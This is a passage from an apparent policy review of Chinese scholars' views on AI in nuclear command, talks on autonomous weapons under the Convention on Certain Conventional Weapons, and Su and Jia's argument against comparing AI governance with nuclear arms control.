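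Sun, a colleague of Chen's at CISS, argued in May 2026 that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is "unrealistic" and that both countries should consider its possible benefits. He proposed identifying the risks at each step in deploying nuclear weapons and deciding to use them, then agreeing on red lines. He also wanted Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control. His approach is more practical than a general pledge, because using AI to screen radar data carries very different risks from using it to order a launch. But it would require governments to discuss systems they keep secret, and Sun expects little openness about these in the near term.

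The 2023 paper dismissed American assurances about human control as unconvincing, but a joint pledge would be another assurance of the same kind. The paper acknowledged that worsening relations made it hard for the two countries to trust each other's commitments, and it offered no way to check them.

Official talks on autonomous weapons predate the review. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons debated in 2013 whether to set up expert meetings on the subject, and Zhu and colleagues count six meetings of the parties' group of government experts by August 2022. Delegations held that humans must keep control of such weapons from development to use. The United States has generally preferred non-binding commitments to a treaty. The talks fit the authors' forecast, since campaigners have kept the issue on the agenda without winning a ban. They do not settle the argument about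 landmines, because a treaty on autonomous weapons is still possible.

### The case against nuclear comparisons

Su and Jia, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think scholars and officials compare AI with nuclear technology too readily. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large facilities, which inspectors can watch, whereas AI spreads through open research and shared software, and its value comes from being used widely. Regulators also know what a nuclear danger looks like, even if they don't know who is hiding one, but nobody can say in advance what dangers AI will bring. Su and Jia therefore expect a mix of national and international rules to suit AI better than a single strong authority. They also warn that Cold War comparisons could push China and the United States towards the arms race they are trying to avoid.

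They cite the 2023 review for the idea that Beijing and Washington can learn from American and Soviet efforts to control nuclear weapons, but the page they cite reports that idea as the opinion of other arms control scholars. In their own conclusion, Zhu and colleagues write that nuclear weapons showed their destructive power from the start, whereas AI is still developing and has to be combined with robots, missiles or computer networks before it can change warfare.

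The criticism applies better to the review's practical advice that the leading AI powers agree on limits and confidence-building measures, much as the superpowers did. It applies less well to the nuclear pledge, which is about actual nuclear weapons and does not depend on a comparison. Su and Jia also quote Chen's 2019 report with Zhu to support their own argument that people should learn to live with uncertainty about AI and not assume the worst.
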